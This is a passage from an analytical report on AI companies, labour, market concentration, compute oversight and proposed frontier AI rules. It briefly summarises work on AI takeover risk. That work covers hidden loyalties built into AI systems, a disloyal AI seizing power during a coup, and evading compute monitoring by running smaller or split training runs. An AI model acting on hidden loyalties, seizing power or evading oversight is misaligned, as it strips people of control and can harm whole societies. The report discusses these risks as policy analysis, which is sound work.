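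Other companies put money into training. Meta's *America's Workforce Academy* (2026) announced $115 million for the first year of a free course in the building trades, with a guaranteed job for every graduate. An earlier Meta course for fibre installers had drawn 35,000 applications in a week. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, said the country needed hundreds of thousands of skilled tradespeople (Benzinga, *Mark Zuckerberg Says America Needs 'Hundreds Of Thousands' Of Skilled Tradespeople*). Within a week Google had pledged $50 million (Phillips, 2026, *Google vows $50M for skilled trades training*). In January, Huang had told the World Economic Forum that pay for building chip plants and data centres had nearly doubled, to six figures (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO says AI boom will create 'six-figure' construction jobs*). Fortune (2026), reporting on a later speech he gave to students, cautioned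 that not all the signs from the trades had been positive.

Dyson and colleagues proclaimed the overthrow of matter in 1994. In April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the people who install steel, lay pipes and pour concrete (NABTU, *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement*, 2026). The claim that AI leaders are detached from physical labour is now wrong if it implies that they have forgotten construction workers exist.

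These are prepared statements from companies that wanted permits, public money and local goodwill. Still, a company that commits $115 million to training electricians knows that it needs them. A more telling weakness is that the statements cover only some workers. Lehane's letter treats minerals as something to stockpile and doesn't mention miners or data workers.

### What a founder can leave to specialists

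Musk's companies employ about 200,000 people, so he can know only a small part of what they do. He told Patel that he goes into detail only where something is holding a company back. He has no regular meetings with the Boring Company, his tunnelling business, because it is doing well without him. Apple went further and made Tim Cook, who had developed its supply chains as chief operating officer, its chief executive in 2011.

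Altman turned to specialists outside the company. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 unions. According to NABTU (2026), its unions and their contractors spend more than $2.5 billion a year on over 1,900 training centres. Altman said NABTU knew how to recruit and train construction workers in large numbers, a skill OpenAI has little reason to have itself.

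It is hard to object to any of this, since nobody expects a hospital director to be able to perform surgery. But specialists report on what their employer asks about, and they have reasons to make it sound good. Musk evidently worries about this. In his engineering reviews, he hears from people two levels below him and forbids them to prepare, because otherwise he would get flattery. This works for a rocket engine because Musk knows what to ask and a wrong answer may lead to an explosion.

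Reporting works less well for conditions at a supplier. A purchasing manager who has to bring down the cost of each labelled image will report that cost. If the labellers can't sleep, nobody at the developer will hear of it unless it is somebody's job to find out, and nothing will change unless that person can hold up an order. Even good information may not be enough. At AllDone, Shestakofsky carried news between the offices, and the contractors' pay was still very low.

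### Labour as a constraint and workers with claims

Much of this disagreement arises because "knowing about labour" can mean two things. A leader can know labour as a production constraint, which means knowing how many people the company needs, with which skills, where they are, what they cost and how quickly it could train more. A leader can also accept that the company owes workers something, such as safety, fair pay or a say in how they work, even when ignoring them would not hurt the company. If an electrician's fall closes a building site for a week, a leader who cares only about the schedule will still want to know why it happened. If a content moderator has nightmares after the contract has ended, no work is delayed, so only a leader who thinks the company owes workers something would ask about them.

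Musk's turbines and Lehane's 20 per cent are evidence that leaders understand constraints. Leo XIV's complaint about hidden workers concerns those workers' claims, so both sides can be right.

When workers are scarce, a company sometimes has to attend to their claims whether or not its leader is inclined to. OpenAI's partnership with NABTU covers labour standards and project safety as well as training. Its first result was an agreement to build a data centre in Saline Township, Michigan, on union terms, with more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices. Meta entered a national partnership with the same unions in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers* (2026). Electricians are hard to replace and have unions to speak for them, so a company that wants its building on time has to listen. This protection is partial even in construction.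 Fortune reports that the data-centre workforce is probably about one-third unionised, like that of commercial construction generally. A data labeller whom a platform can replace the same day has much less bargaining power.

The presence of Apple's engineers in the factories did not prevent serious harm there. Michigan Public's *How Apple turbocharged China's development* (2025) describes very long hours and meagre pay on Chinese assembly lines, and suicides at the factories of Foxconn, Apple's manufacturing partner, which at one point put up nets to stop people from killing themselves. The Internet Governance Project's *A review of Apple in China* (2025) defends the arrangement, arguing that wages rose and that people working 12-hour days were still better off than in the poor villages they came from. Many of them would have been worse off if Apple had simply left, but a job can be better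 than village life and still be more dangerous or worse paid than it needs to be. Engineers can spend months in a plant getting a phone casing right to a fraction of a millimetre without asking how long the shifts are.

Musk's remarks to Patel about refining show how a leader can understand labour as a constraint without discussing workers' claims. He described how rare-earth ore from American mines goes by train and ship to China, where refiners process it and manufacturers turn it into magnets and motor parts that return to America. He wants more refineries in the United States, and Tesla already has one for lithium and one for nickel in Texas. Patel's co-host, John Collison, asked why people couldn't do the work. "You can, you just run out of humans," Musk replied. He said that China has four times as many people, that he thinks they work harder on average, and that very few Americans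 are eager to refine ore. His solution is Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot.

Musk's answer deals with how many workers there are, how hard they work and how few of them want the job. Suppose a refinery has 100 vacancies and 40 people apply. A leader thinking about constraints would see a shortage of 60 workers, which robots might well solve. A leader thinking about claims would also ask whether so few applied because the pay was too low or the shifts too long, and whether the 40 who took the job had any safe way to complain. Musk's questioners were asking about competition with China, so his answers are poor evidence of how he treats the people in his refineries, though they are better evidence that knowing production in detail doesn't by itself lead anyone to ask what those people need.

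## The case that concentrated control is dangerous whoever holds it

Critics of concentrated control worry more about the position than about the person who holds it. A refinery owner can pay well and deal with every complaint, yet still be the only employer for miles around. Leo XIV condemned the new AI monopolies on moral grounds, whereas economists, antitrust campaigners and AI risk researchers have argued mainly from incentives. Some fear what a few sellers can do to customers, rivals and lawmakers. Others fear what owners and rulers might do once they no longer need workers, officials and soldiers.

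### Why a few firms may end up with the market

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, start with what a model costs. Training it is a large fixed cost, adapting it to a particular use, such as medical advice, costs much less, and answering each question is cheap. The average cost per customer therefore falls as the number of customers grows. Suppose training costs $1 billion, to be recovered in a year, and serving a customer costs $20 a year. A developer with 10 million customers has to charge each of them $120 a year to break even ($100 for training and $20 for service), while one with 100 million has to charge only $30 ($10 for training and $20 for service). The larger developer can undercut the smaller one and still make a profit. It can also spread the cost of training over many uses, because the same model can edit prose, check computer code and plan holidays.

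The fixed cost was also growing fast, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for frontier models had risen about threefold a year. Data is another barrier. Large technology companies hold emails, searches and videos that newcomers can't collect, and 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-gathering software. Developers can partly replace human writing with text that models generate, but this takes more compute, so a newcomer short of data needs more chips. Researchers also prefer employers who already have the chips.

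All this gives developers a reason to join with companies that have chips, data or customers, as Google's divisions already combine these under one owner. It also creates a risk that the market will tip: the leading firm's revenue pays for a better model, which attracts more customers, and the cycle repeats until rivals drop out.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found little sign of monopoly among developers. When they first drafted their paper, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed it, and users comparing answers from the two top-ranked models preferred OpenAI's only about 55 per cent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in under 20 months, and prices barely covered running costs. This is close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut each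 other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit.

That is good for customers, but at such prices nobody recovers *F*. Developers can keep going only while investors or a richer parent company pay for training, so today's fierce competition could still leave only a few survivors. Korinek and Vipra also point out that newcomers willing to spend enough can still enter, as Musk's xAI did when it reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Very few people could have spent what Musk did, and xAI has since become part of SpaceX.

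The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against corporate power in technology, draws a harsher conclusion in *Artificial Power* (2025). The main players by then were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, and two developers backed by large technology companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, even though challengers had seemed ready to disrupt the market in 2023. *Artificial Power* argues that start-ups cannot grow without the big firms' infrastructure. It also dismisses AI as a bubble and doubts that it works well. The doubt about how well AI works has held up badly, but the argument about concentration doesn't depend on it, because control over a product is worth more if the product is useful.

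### What a dominant firm can do

The simplest way to exploit concentrated control is to raise prices. Competition has made this hard for AI developers, but buyers have less choice further up the supply chain. At the end of 2023, NVIDIA supplied chips to all the leading developers. By Akimitsu's formula for input costs, if chips made up half the cost of running a model, a 10 per cent rise in their price would raise that cost by 5 per cent. All developers would face the increase at once, so customers would probably end up paying much of it. The AI Now Institute reports that cloud companies also add AI features to office software that businesses already depend on and charge more for the package.

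A supplier can also refuse to sell, or make some customers wait. Britain's competition authority named this as a key risk in 2024, and the US Department of Justice was reportedly concerned about how NVIDIA allocates its chips, according to Korinek and Vipra. Customers may defer to a supplier they depend on even if it never threatens them. In 2025 the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and the head of Perplexity, an AI search company, said he would want to buy it. The AI Now Institute says he then pandered to Google because his company depended on it. The judge later declined to order a sale. But suppliers can also depend on their customers. SpaceX can cancel Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 at short notice, but it would lose a very large tenant.

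A company that supplies its own rivals can reserve its best resources for itself. Google could give Gemini first access to its newest chips, or build Gemini into Android phones while Anthropic has to reach users some other way. Even a free product can come with terms that shut rivals out. Meta released Llama as an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters so that others could run it. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which Korinek and Vipra interpret as a way to keep rival social networks from benefiting. Almost everyone else could use Llama for free, so Meta shut out a handful of competitors while giving the public something valuable.

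Finally, a rich company can influence the rules. The AI Now Institute accuses the industry of presenting regulation as a barrier to innovation and using competition with China to avoid scrutiny. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, describe political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spending millions on opposite sides of a congressional primary in New York. They regard both companies' talk of safety as mostly marketing, since each gains if voters believe its products are immensely powerful, but they give little evidence for this claim about motives. Two companies that fund opposing candidates may also partly offset each other's influence. But if the argument over AI policy is between Anthropic's preferred rules and OpenAI's, people who want something else may struggle to be heard.

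Companies also have influence they don't have to buy, which political scientists call structural power. It comes from controlling investment, jobs or services that a government needs. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible downsides of restraining it will grow, even if restraint would be worth it.

Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, think opponents of AI companies are wrong to concentrate on data centres. American companies are spending about three-quarters of a trillion dollars on data-centre infrastructure in 2026, but the market for business software alone is about twice that, and AI companies hope to capture the value of whole industries, including law, design and management. They can withstand losing some fights over data centres, and they can also win them. In Saline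 Township, where OpenAI's data centre is going up on union terms, local officials voted to reject the project, but the developers sued the township of 3,000 people and forced a settlement.

Schneier and Sanders weaken their essay's warning by suggesting that demand for central data centres may fall as models shrink enough to run on people's own phones and computers. If so, the owners of those data centres would lose much of their ability to set prices or refuse access. The companies might still dominate through their apps and customers, but that would be a different kind of control and would need different rules.

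### Why coal miners could make demands

Workers could once restrain owners by threatening to stop work, without relying on competition law. Mitchell (2009) argues in *Carbon democracy* that coal made this threat unusually effective. Before coal, people got most of their energy from crops, pasture, wood, wind and water, which were spread across the countryside. Coal came from a few districts and travelled along a few railways and canals to cities, factories and ports. Thousands of workers at the main junctions could slow the flow of energy or cut it off.

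Miners were also unusually independent. They worked underground in pairs, usually decided for themselves where to cut, and rarely saw a supervisor. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries. In Germany, a wave of coal strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into supporting labour reforms. He called an international conference on labour standards for March 1890. On the day it opened, miners in England and Wales began a strike that grew to 260,000 people.

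After the massacre of striking miners at Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the Rockefeller family, who owned the mines, hired the Canadian labour expert Mackenzie King to devise a new way of managing workers. King, who later became Canada's prime minister and the architect of its welfare state, warned that a shutdown of mines and railways could paralyse a nation more effectively than a wartime blockade. Mitchell concludes that the difficulty of fighting such strikes helped push owners and their political allies to accept welfare programmes and votes for all. *Democracy and fossil fuels* (2017) reproduces a passage from the book in which he writes that earlier workers had plenty of demands but lacked "an effective way of forcing the powerful to listen".

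Oil weakened this power. Underground pressure brings it to the surface, so producing it takes fewer workers per unit of energy, and they work above ground, where managers can watch them. Pipelines and tankers replaced railwaymen and stokers. If workers at one oilfield went on strike, a company could redirect its ships to another oilfield. After the Second World War, American planners sent scarce steel to build a pipeline across Arabia, partly to reduce the power of Europe's coal miners. Oil installations also employed few local people. In Tripoli, Lebanon, one cotton mill employed four times as many people as the oil terminal and refinery, which handled two million tons a year.

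Mitchell's history also shows that workers could control a chokepoint and still lose. In 1948 Iraqi oil workers shut down a vital pumping station for two weeks. The company surrounded it with machine guns and cut off their food, and the strike leaders ended up in prison. Coal strikes sometimes failed too, and the extension of the vote had other causes, including wars and long campaigns by people with no connection to mining. Labban notes in *Book Review* that Mitchell denies that energy determines politics, despite "a meticulous argument to the contrary". It is safer to conclude that workers who could interrupt a necessary supply had a better chance of winning concessions from governments that were reluctant to shoot them.

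In the AI supply chain, scarce electricians and TSMC's process engineers are in roughly the miners' position, while data labellers, whom a platform can replace the same day, are closer to oil workers.

### When owners and rulers need fewer people

Suppose AI could also do the electrician's work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general account of what might follow. Its premise is that economies and governments serve people tolerably well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems depend on human labour and thought. About 60 per cent of American national income goes to labour, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, companies and governments that keep people on will lose ground to those that don't. The economy and the state will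 then drift away from what people want, and harm in one will spread to the other, for example when companies use their new wealth to change laws. Eventually people will have too little influence to reverse these changes.

The doubtful step in the argument is that people who lose their economic usefulness will also lose their political influence. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that retired people live among workers and soldiers who hope to retire one day, so nobody knows how long retired people's influence would last without the support of those groups. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes a different premise, that AI progress will continue without interruption. So far it has, but the full argument requires it to continue until AI can replace people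 in nearly every role, including physical ones.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those organisations' hold on power. It predicts that once AI can do almost any job more cheaply than people, governments will live on taxes from AI companies, and schools and hospitals will no longer pay for themselves. The paper bases this argument on the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals has less reason to educate its citizens.

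The comparison rests on government revenue. Mitchell criticises writers on the oil curse for this focus, because they study what governments do with oil revenue and neglect how people produce and move the oil. Miners had power because they could stop the supply of coal, however much tax they paid. Drago and Laine therefore describe the loss of a second kind of leverage, which citizens have because governments depend on them for revenue.

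Drago and Laine's own evidence shows that this leverage does not fully explain how states treat people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. (*Position* (2026), which makes a similar argument about AI, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with its record on child mortality.) Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a well-run democracy before it found oil, and that Gulf monarchs built welfare states because they feared revolt. They argue that better surveillance and armed drones would remove that fear. Their argument therefore depends on a premise about force as well as the premise that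 income decides how states treat people.

Someone who wants to seize a country illegally has always needed many helpers, any of whom might refuse, desert or warn others. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could reduce that need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. The leaders of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems they sell to the army. A few insiders could keep the best capabilities in hacking, weapons design and strategy to themselves. The argument holds only if AI can do these jobs, a small group can command it, and opponents have nothing comparable.

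The second requirement looks the most fragile. One reader discussing the report on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to take power and then hand it over, and that they could not easily use people to keep it under control. Even so, the same reader argued that an attempted coup could make it very easy for a disloyal AI to seize power for itself.

### Needing workers and knowing about them

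According to the detachment claim, founders overlook people they still depend on. The arguments about automation are that founders could stop depending on these people, even if they know them well. OpenAI agreed to union terms in Michigan when tradespeople were scarce. If Musk's Optimus robots could wire a data centre, the electricians would still have their skills and their union, but a strike would no longer stop construction.

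Depending on people's work has never by itself guaranteed them decent treatment, because it restrains an owner only where they can refuse to work. Jefferson depended every day on the people he enslaved, but the law and the threat of violence prevented them from withholding their work.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models this point formally. In the model, humans can rely on their leverage over an AI only while *d* + *c* > *s*, where *d* is the AI's dependence on humans, *c* is the cost to it of a conflict with them, and *s* is the share of resources that humans need. With invented figures of 0.3 for *d*, 0.1 for *c* and 0.2 for *s*, the condition holds. If automation reduces *d* to 0.05, the left side falls to 0.15 and the condition fails. The paper also applies the model to a world in which some people control the AI. Those people take the AI's place,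 and a further quantity, α, represents how much they care about everyone else.

This complicates the idea that concentrated control is equally dangerous whoever holds it. While owners need workers, callous and kind owners face some of the same limits. Once owners no longer need them, people without leverage depend on α and on the laws that still bind the owners. A founder's beliefs about other people would then matter more than they do today, because the founder would face fewer constraints in acting on them. A critic of concentration would answer that this is a good reason not to let things get that far.

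### What critics of concentration propose

The AI Now Institute wants governments to break up big companies. In AI, this could mean separating cloud businesses from model businesses, so that Google, for example, could rent out data centres or develop Gemini, but not both. A cloud company without its own model would have no reason to give other companies' models worse service.

The main objection is that separation can raise prices. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units at price *p*, and each unit costs 20 to supply. A monopolist that owned both the cloud and the model would make the most profit by charging 60, and would sell 40 units. If separate monopolists owned them, the cloud company would charge the developer 60, the developer would add its own margin and charge 80, and customers would buy only 20 units. Economists call this double marginalisation. The problem is smaller where several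 cloud companies compete, as Amazon, Microsoft and Google do, because they hold down each other's margins. Separation would also not change the chip supply.

Stricter merger control would stop firms from buying their competitors or suppliers. The AI Now Institute points to Arm, a chip designer that NVIDIA tried to buy. After the deal failed, Arm listed its shares and did well, though its success doesn't show how it would have fared under NVIDIA. New rules would also have to cover deals that aren't formally mergers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy" and list similar ones by Amazon and Google.

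Opponents of tighter merger rules answer that a high market share doesn't prove market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that authorities must examine each market to tell whether this has happened. Korinek and Vipra warn regulators against "fighting the previous war" by treating AI developers like social networks. Merger control also does little about companies that grow by building their own products instead of buying other companies.

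Neither measure does much about automation. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, competition drives companies to replace people, so a market with more rivals could automate sooner. Other proposals address this problem more directly. Schneier and Sanders want to tax AI computation, and *Position* calls for a tax on AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens. But a state living on such a tax would have the income that Drago and Laine fear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking AI systems for hidden loyalties, sharing the strongest ones with several institutions, and buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier. Wider sharing makes it harder for one group to get far ahead, but it also gives more people the chance to misuse a dangerous system.

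With public compute, a government would own or pay for data centres and open them to universities, small firms and public services, giving people an alternative to the large companies. Schneier and Sanders support a movement for "Public AI", meaning models developed under public control and for public benefit. Cost is a problem. The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside more than $50 billion for the domestic chip industry, about a fifteenth of what American companies are spending on data-centre infrastructure this year. Much of the money would also go to the companies whose power it was supposed to reduce, since a public data centre would probably buy NVIDIA's chips. The AI Now Institute is suspicious of subsidies in the name of "public-interest AI" for a similar reason.

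The more serious objection is that public ownership can concentrate control in a government. In another essay, Schneier and Sanders argue that the United States should nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. That would replace shareholders with officials who also command the police and the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include heads of government among the people who might use AI to seize power. A public data centre would therefore need firm limits on who can direct its use, and courts or legislators able to enforce them.

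## The case that a few large developers are tolerable or easier to govern

People who worry less about concentration tend to make two arguments at once. One is that the leading developers have less power than they appear to, because competitors keep overtaking them and cheaper models follow close behind. The other is that a few firms are in charge and that this is an advantage, since a government can inspect a handful of companies and their very large data centres more easily than thousands of small developers. It is possible to hold both views, but the competition that supports the first makes oversight harder. Each new competitor is another company to inspect, and once anyone can download a model, an inspector can't know everyone who runs it.

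### How long a technical lead lasts

Leads among the top AI developers are short. The research group Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The previous record was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, ending Anthropic's clear lead there after about a week. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester with its own index, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second.

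Open-weight models trail closed models, which people can use only through their owners' servers, by some months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag from the first day a closed model had publicly matched its score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with 337 points against 368 for Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached 337 points 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. By this measure, the lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and Kimi's was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

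Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete.

These figures probably make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model for public questions, or train on them by accident. Raschka also points out that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If the companies hold those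 models back, a comparison of public models will miss part of their lead.

Open models put pressure on prices. In September the best of them trailed the closed leader by three points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and cost 60 per cent as much, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open software. The newsletter Interconnects describes a market in which many people still pay for the most capable model, but the cost of any given task drops sharply once an open model can do it. A tenant who wants a lease clause explained doesn't need the newest model, so nobody can charge that tenant much for long. But a company that wants to automate AI research may highly value a three-month lead, and competition from older models does little to limit what it would pay.

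Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and that the long-run gap depends more on economics than on ability. This resembles the cycle Korinek and Vipra described, in which a leader's revenue pays for a better model. So far the cycle has not shut out the followers. Raschka puts the lag at 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 six months later. Lags of this size have persisted through more than two years of very fast progress.

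### Rivals with the same suppliers

Competition among AI developers does not imply competition in chips or cloud services. Five developers of equal size could all buy their processors from one company, and competing harder would make them bid more urgently for its next shipment. Anthropic competes with SpaceX's models but rents Colossus 1 from SpaceX. Amazon, one of the three main cloud companies, makes the leading American open-weight model.

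Open models can even strengthen suppliers. In July 2026 NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta were among the first 25 signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter calling for wider use of open-weight models. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) reports that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Models and processors are complements, meaning that a lower price for one raises demand for the other. A hospital that pays nothing for a model can spend more on the computers that run it. NVIDIA may sincerely believe that open models are good for security and prosperity, but their wider use would increase its chip sales either way.

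An open model does weaken one kind of control. A business that has downloaded Ergo can move it from Amazon's servers to Microsoft's or to its own, whereas a business that depends on a closed model can use it only where the owner offers it. Judging how much competition NVIDIA faces from the cloud companies' own chips requires measuring market shares separately at each stage, because the speed at which Claude and GPT models overtake each other doesn't show it.

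### Why large training runs are hard to hide

The oversight defence starts from physical facts about chips, which Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Unlike data or algorithms, which anyone can copy, a chip is a physical object in one place. Authorities can detect large numbers of chips, count them and deny people access to them, and very few companies can make the best ones. Sastry and colleagues proposed that governments use compute to see who is training what, steer resources towards useful projects, and enforce rules by cutting off developers who break them.

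A large training run is visible because it needs so many processors and so much electricity. A run that needs *C* calculations and lasts *t* seconds requires *N* = *C*/(*rt*) processors, where *r* is the number of calculations each processor sustains per second. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives about 10²⁷ calculations for leading frontier models. If a modern processor sustains 10¹⁵ calculations a second and the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the developer needs about 116,000 processors. At Musk's figure of roughly three kilowatts each, they draw about 350 megawatts, most of the capacity of TeraWulf's Kentucky campus.

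Many outsiders have information about a data center of that size. The chip designer knows how many processors it sold and to whom. The utility has to approve the power connection, and local officials have to issue permits. The cooling equipment is visible from above, and Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* project (2025) uses satellite images of it, along with permits and company statements, to estimate how much power the biggest sites can use.

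Smaller runs are much easier to hide. On the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ calculations needs about 1,160 processors and 3.5 megawatts, which would fit unnoticed in an ordinary commercial data centre. As developers learn to get the same ability from less compute, a model that once needed a conspicuous site can be trained at an inconspicuous one. A developer can also spread a run over several sites, though this slows it somewhat. Power readings don't show whether a site is training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, because both keep the processors busy.

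A later paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025), therefore describes six largely independent ways for governments to check how a developer is using thousands of chips, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and programmes that protect whistleblowers. At the time, much of the equipment did not exist or had not been seriously tested. Both papers also warn that these tools could themselves concentrate power, since a government able to shut down dangerous training runs could also shut down those of its political opponents.

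This kind of oversight depends on having only a few chip makers and large sites, but the number of developers needn't be small. Twenty developers renting from five cloud companies would produce much the same records of shipments, permits and power contracts as four developers would. Separating cloud businesses from model businesses might even help, because a cloud company with no models of its own would have less reason to conceal a training run. The argument therefore supports concentration among suppliers more than concentration among frontier developers.

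A government can also see a project without having authority over it. Officials in Saline Township knew where OpenAI's data centre would stand but could not keep it out.

### What three American states require

State laws already rely on the small number of frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). It will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is small compared with Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1, so the law will depend more on publicity than on fines.

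Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit goes considerably further than disclosure because someone outside the company checks whether it follows its published framework.

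None of the three laws regulates developers' market power or working conditions at their suppliers. They deal with catastrophic harm, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A data labeller's nightmares and a cloud company's refusal to serve a rival both fall outside that definition. SB 53's new whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, which leaves out people who label data for a contractor. The law comes closest to addressing market power in its plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers an alternative to the large companies but would not restrict those companies.

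### Amodei's plan and the charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stricter federal rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must slow down enough to make the technology safe. The essay names five elements for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

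1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
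3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. After training a much stronger model, a developer might have to wait before using it to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
5. Legislation would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

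In his first essay on the subject, in September, Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators could see what the processors are doing, which satellite images and power meters don't show. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. It has also adopted a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may do research on its successors, and has postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei writes that nobody should rely on these voluntary steps, because a single company that defects could endanger the public.

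David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the industry they regulate. He argues that "big labs can absorb" the fixed costs of compliance and small firms can't. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that takes in $20 billion, and half of revenue at one that takes in $40 million.

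How far the objection applies depends on where lawmakers set the threshold. Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, about a hundredth of a leading frontier run. If each processor costs $3 an hour, the 10²⁵ run described above would cost about $8 million, which a fairly small start-up could afford, while the frontier run would cost more than $800 million. California sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and imposes some duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. With a revenue floor at that level, the hypothetical $20 million bill could never exceed 4 per cent of a company's revenue. Sacks is right that a low threshold would burden small firms, but lawmakers could avoid this with a higher threshold or a revenue floor and still regulate Anthropic and OpenAI.

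Critics on the other side think Anthropic asked for too little. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm from specified causes, on the scale that California's law defines. It would also have overridden some state AI laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

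Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft put existing proposals into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) was unpersuaded, arguing in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft. Amodei's November plan does give the government wider power to block models, including those a company uses only internally.

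The draft is better evidence of capture than the November plan. A company seeking weak limits on itself has an obvious motive, whereas one that invites the government to halt its training is at least taking a risk. Even so, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and a limit on every company's speed tends to keep the leader ahead.

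### What safety rules could do to open models

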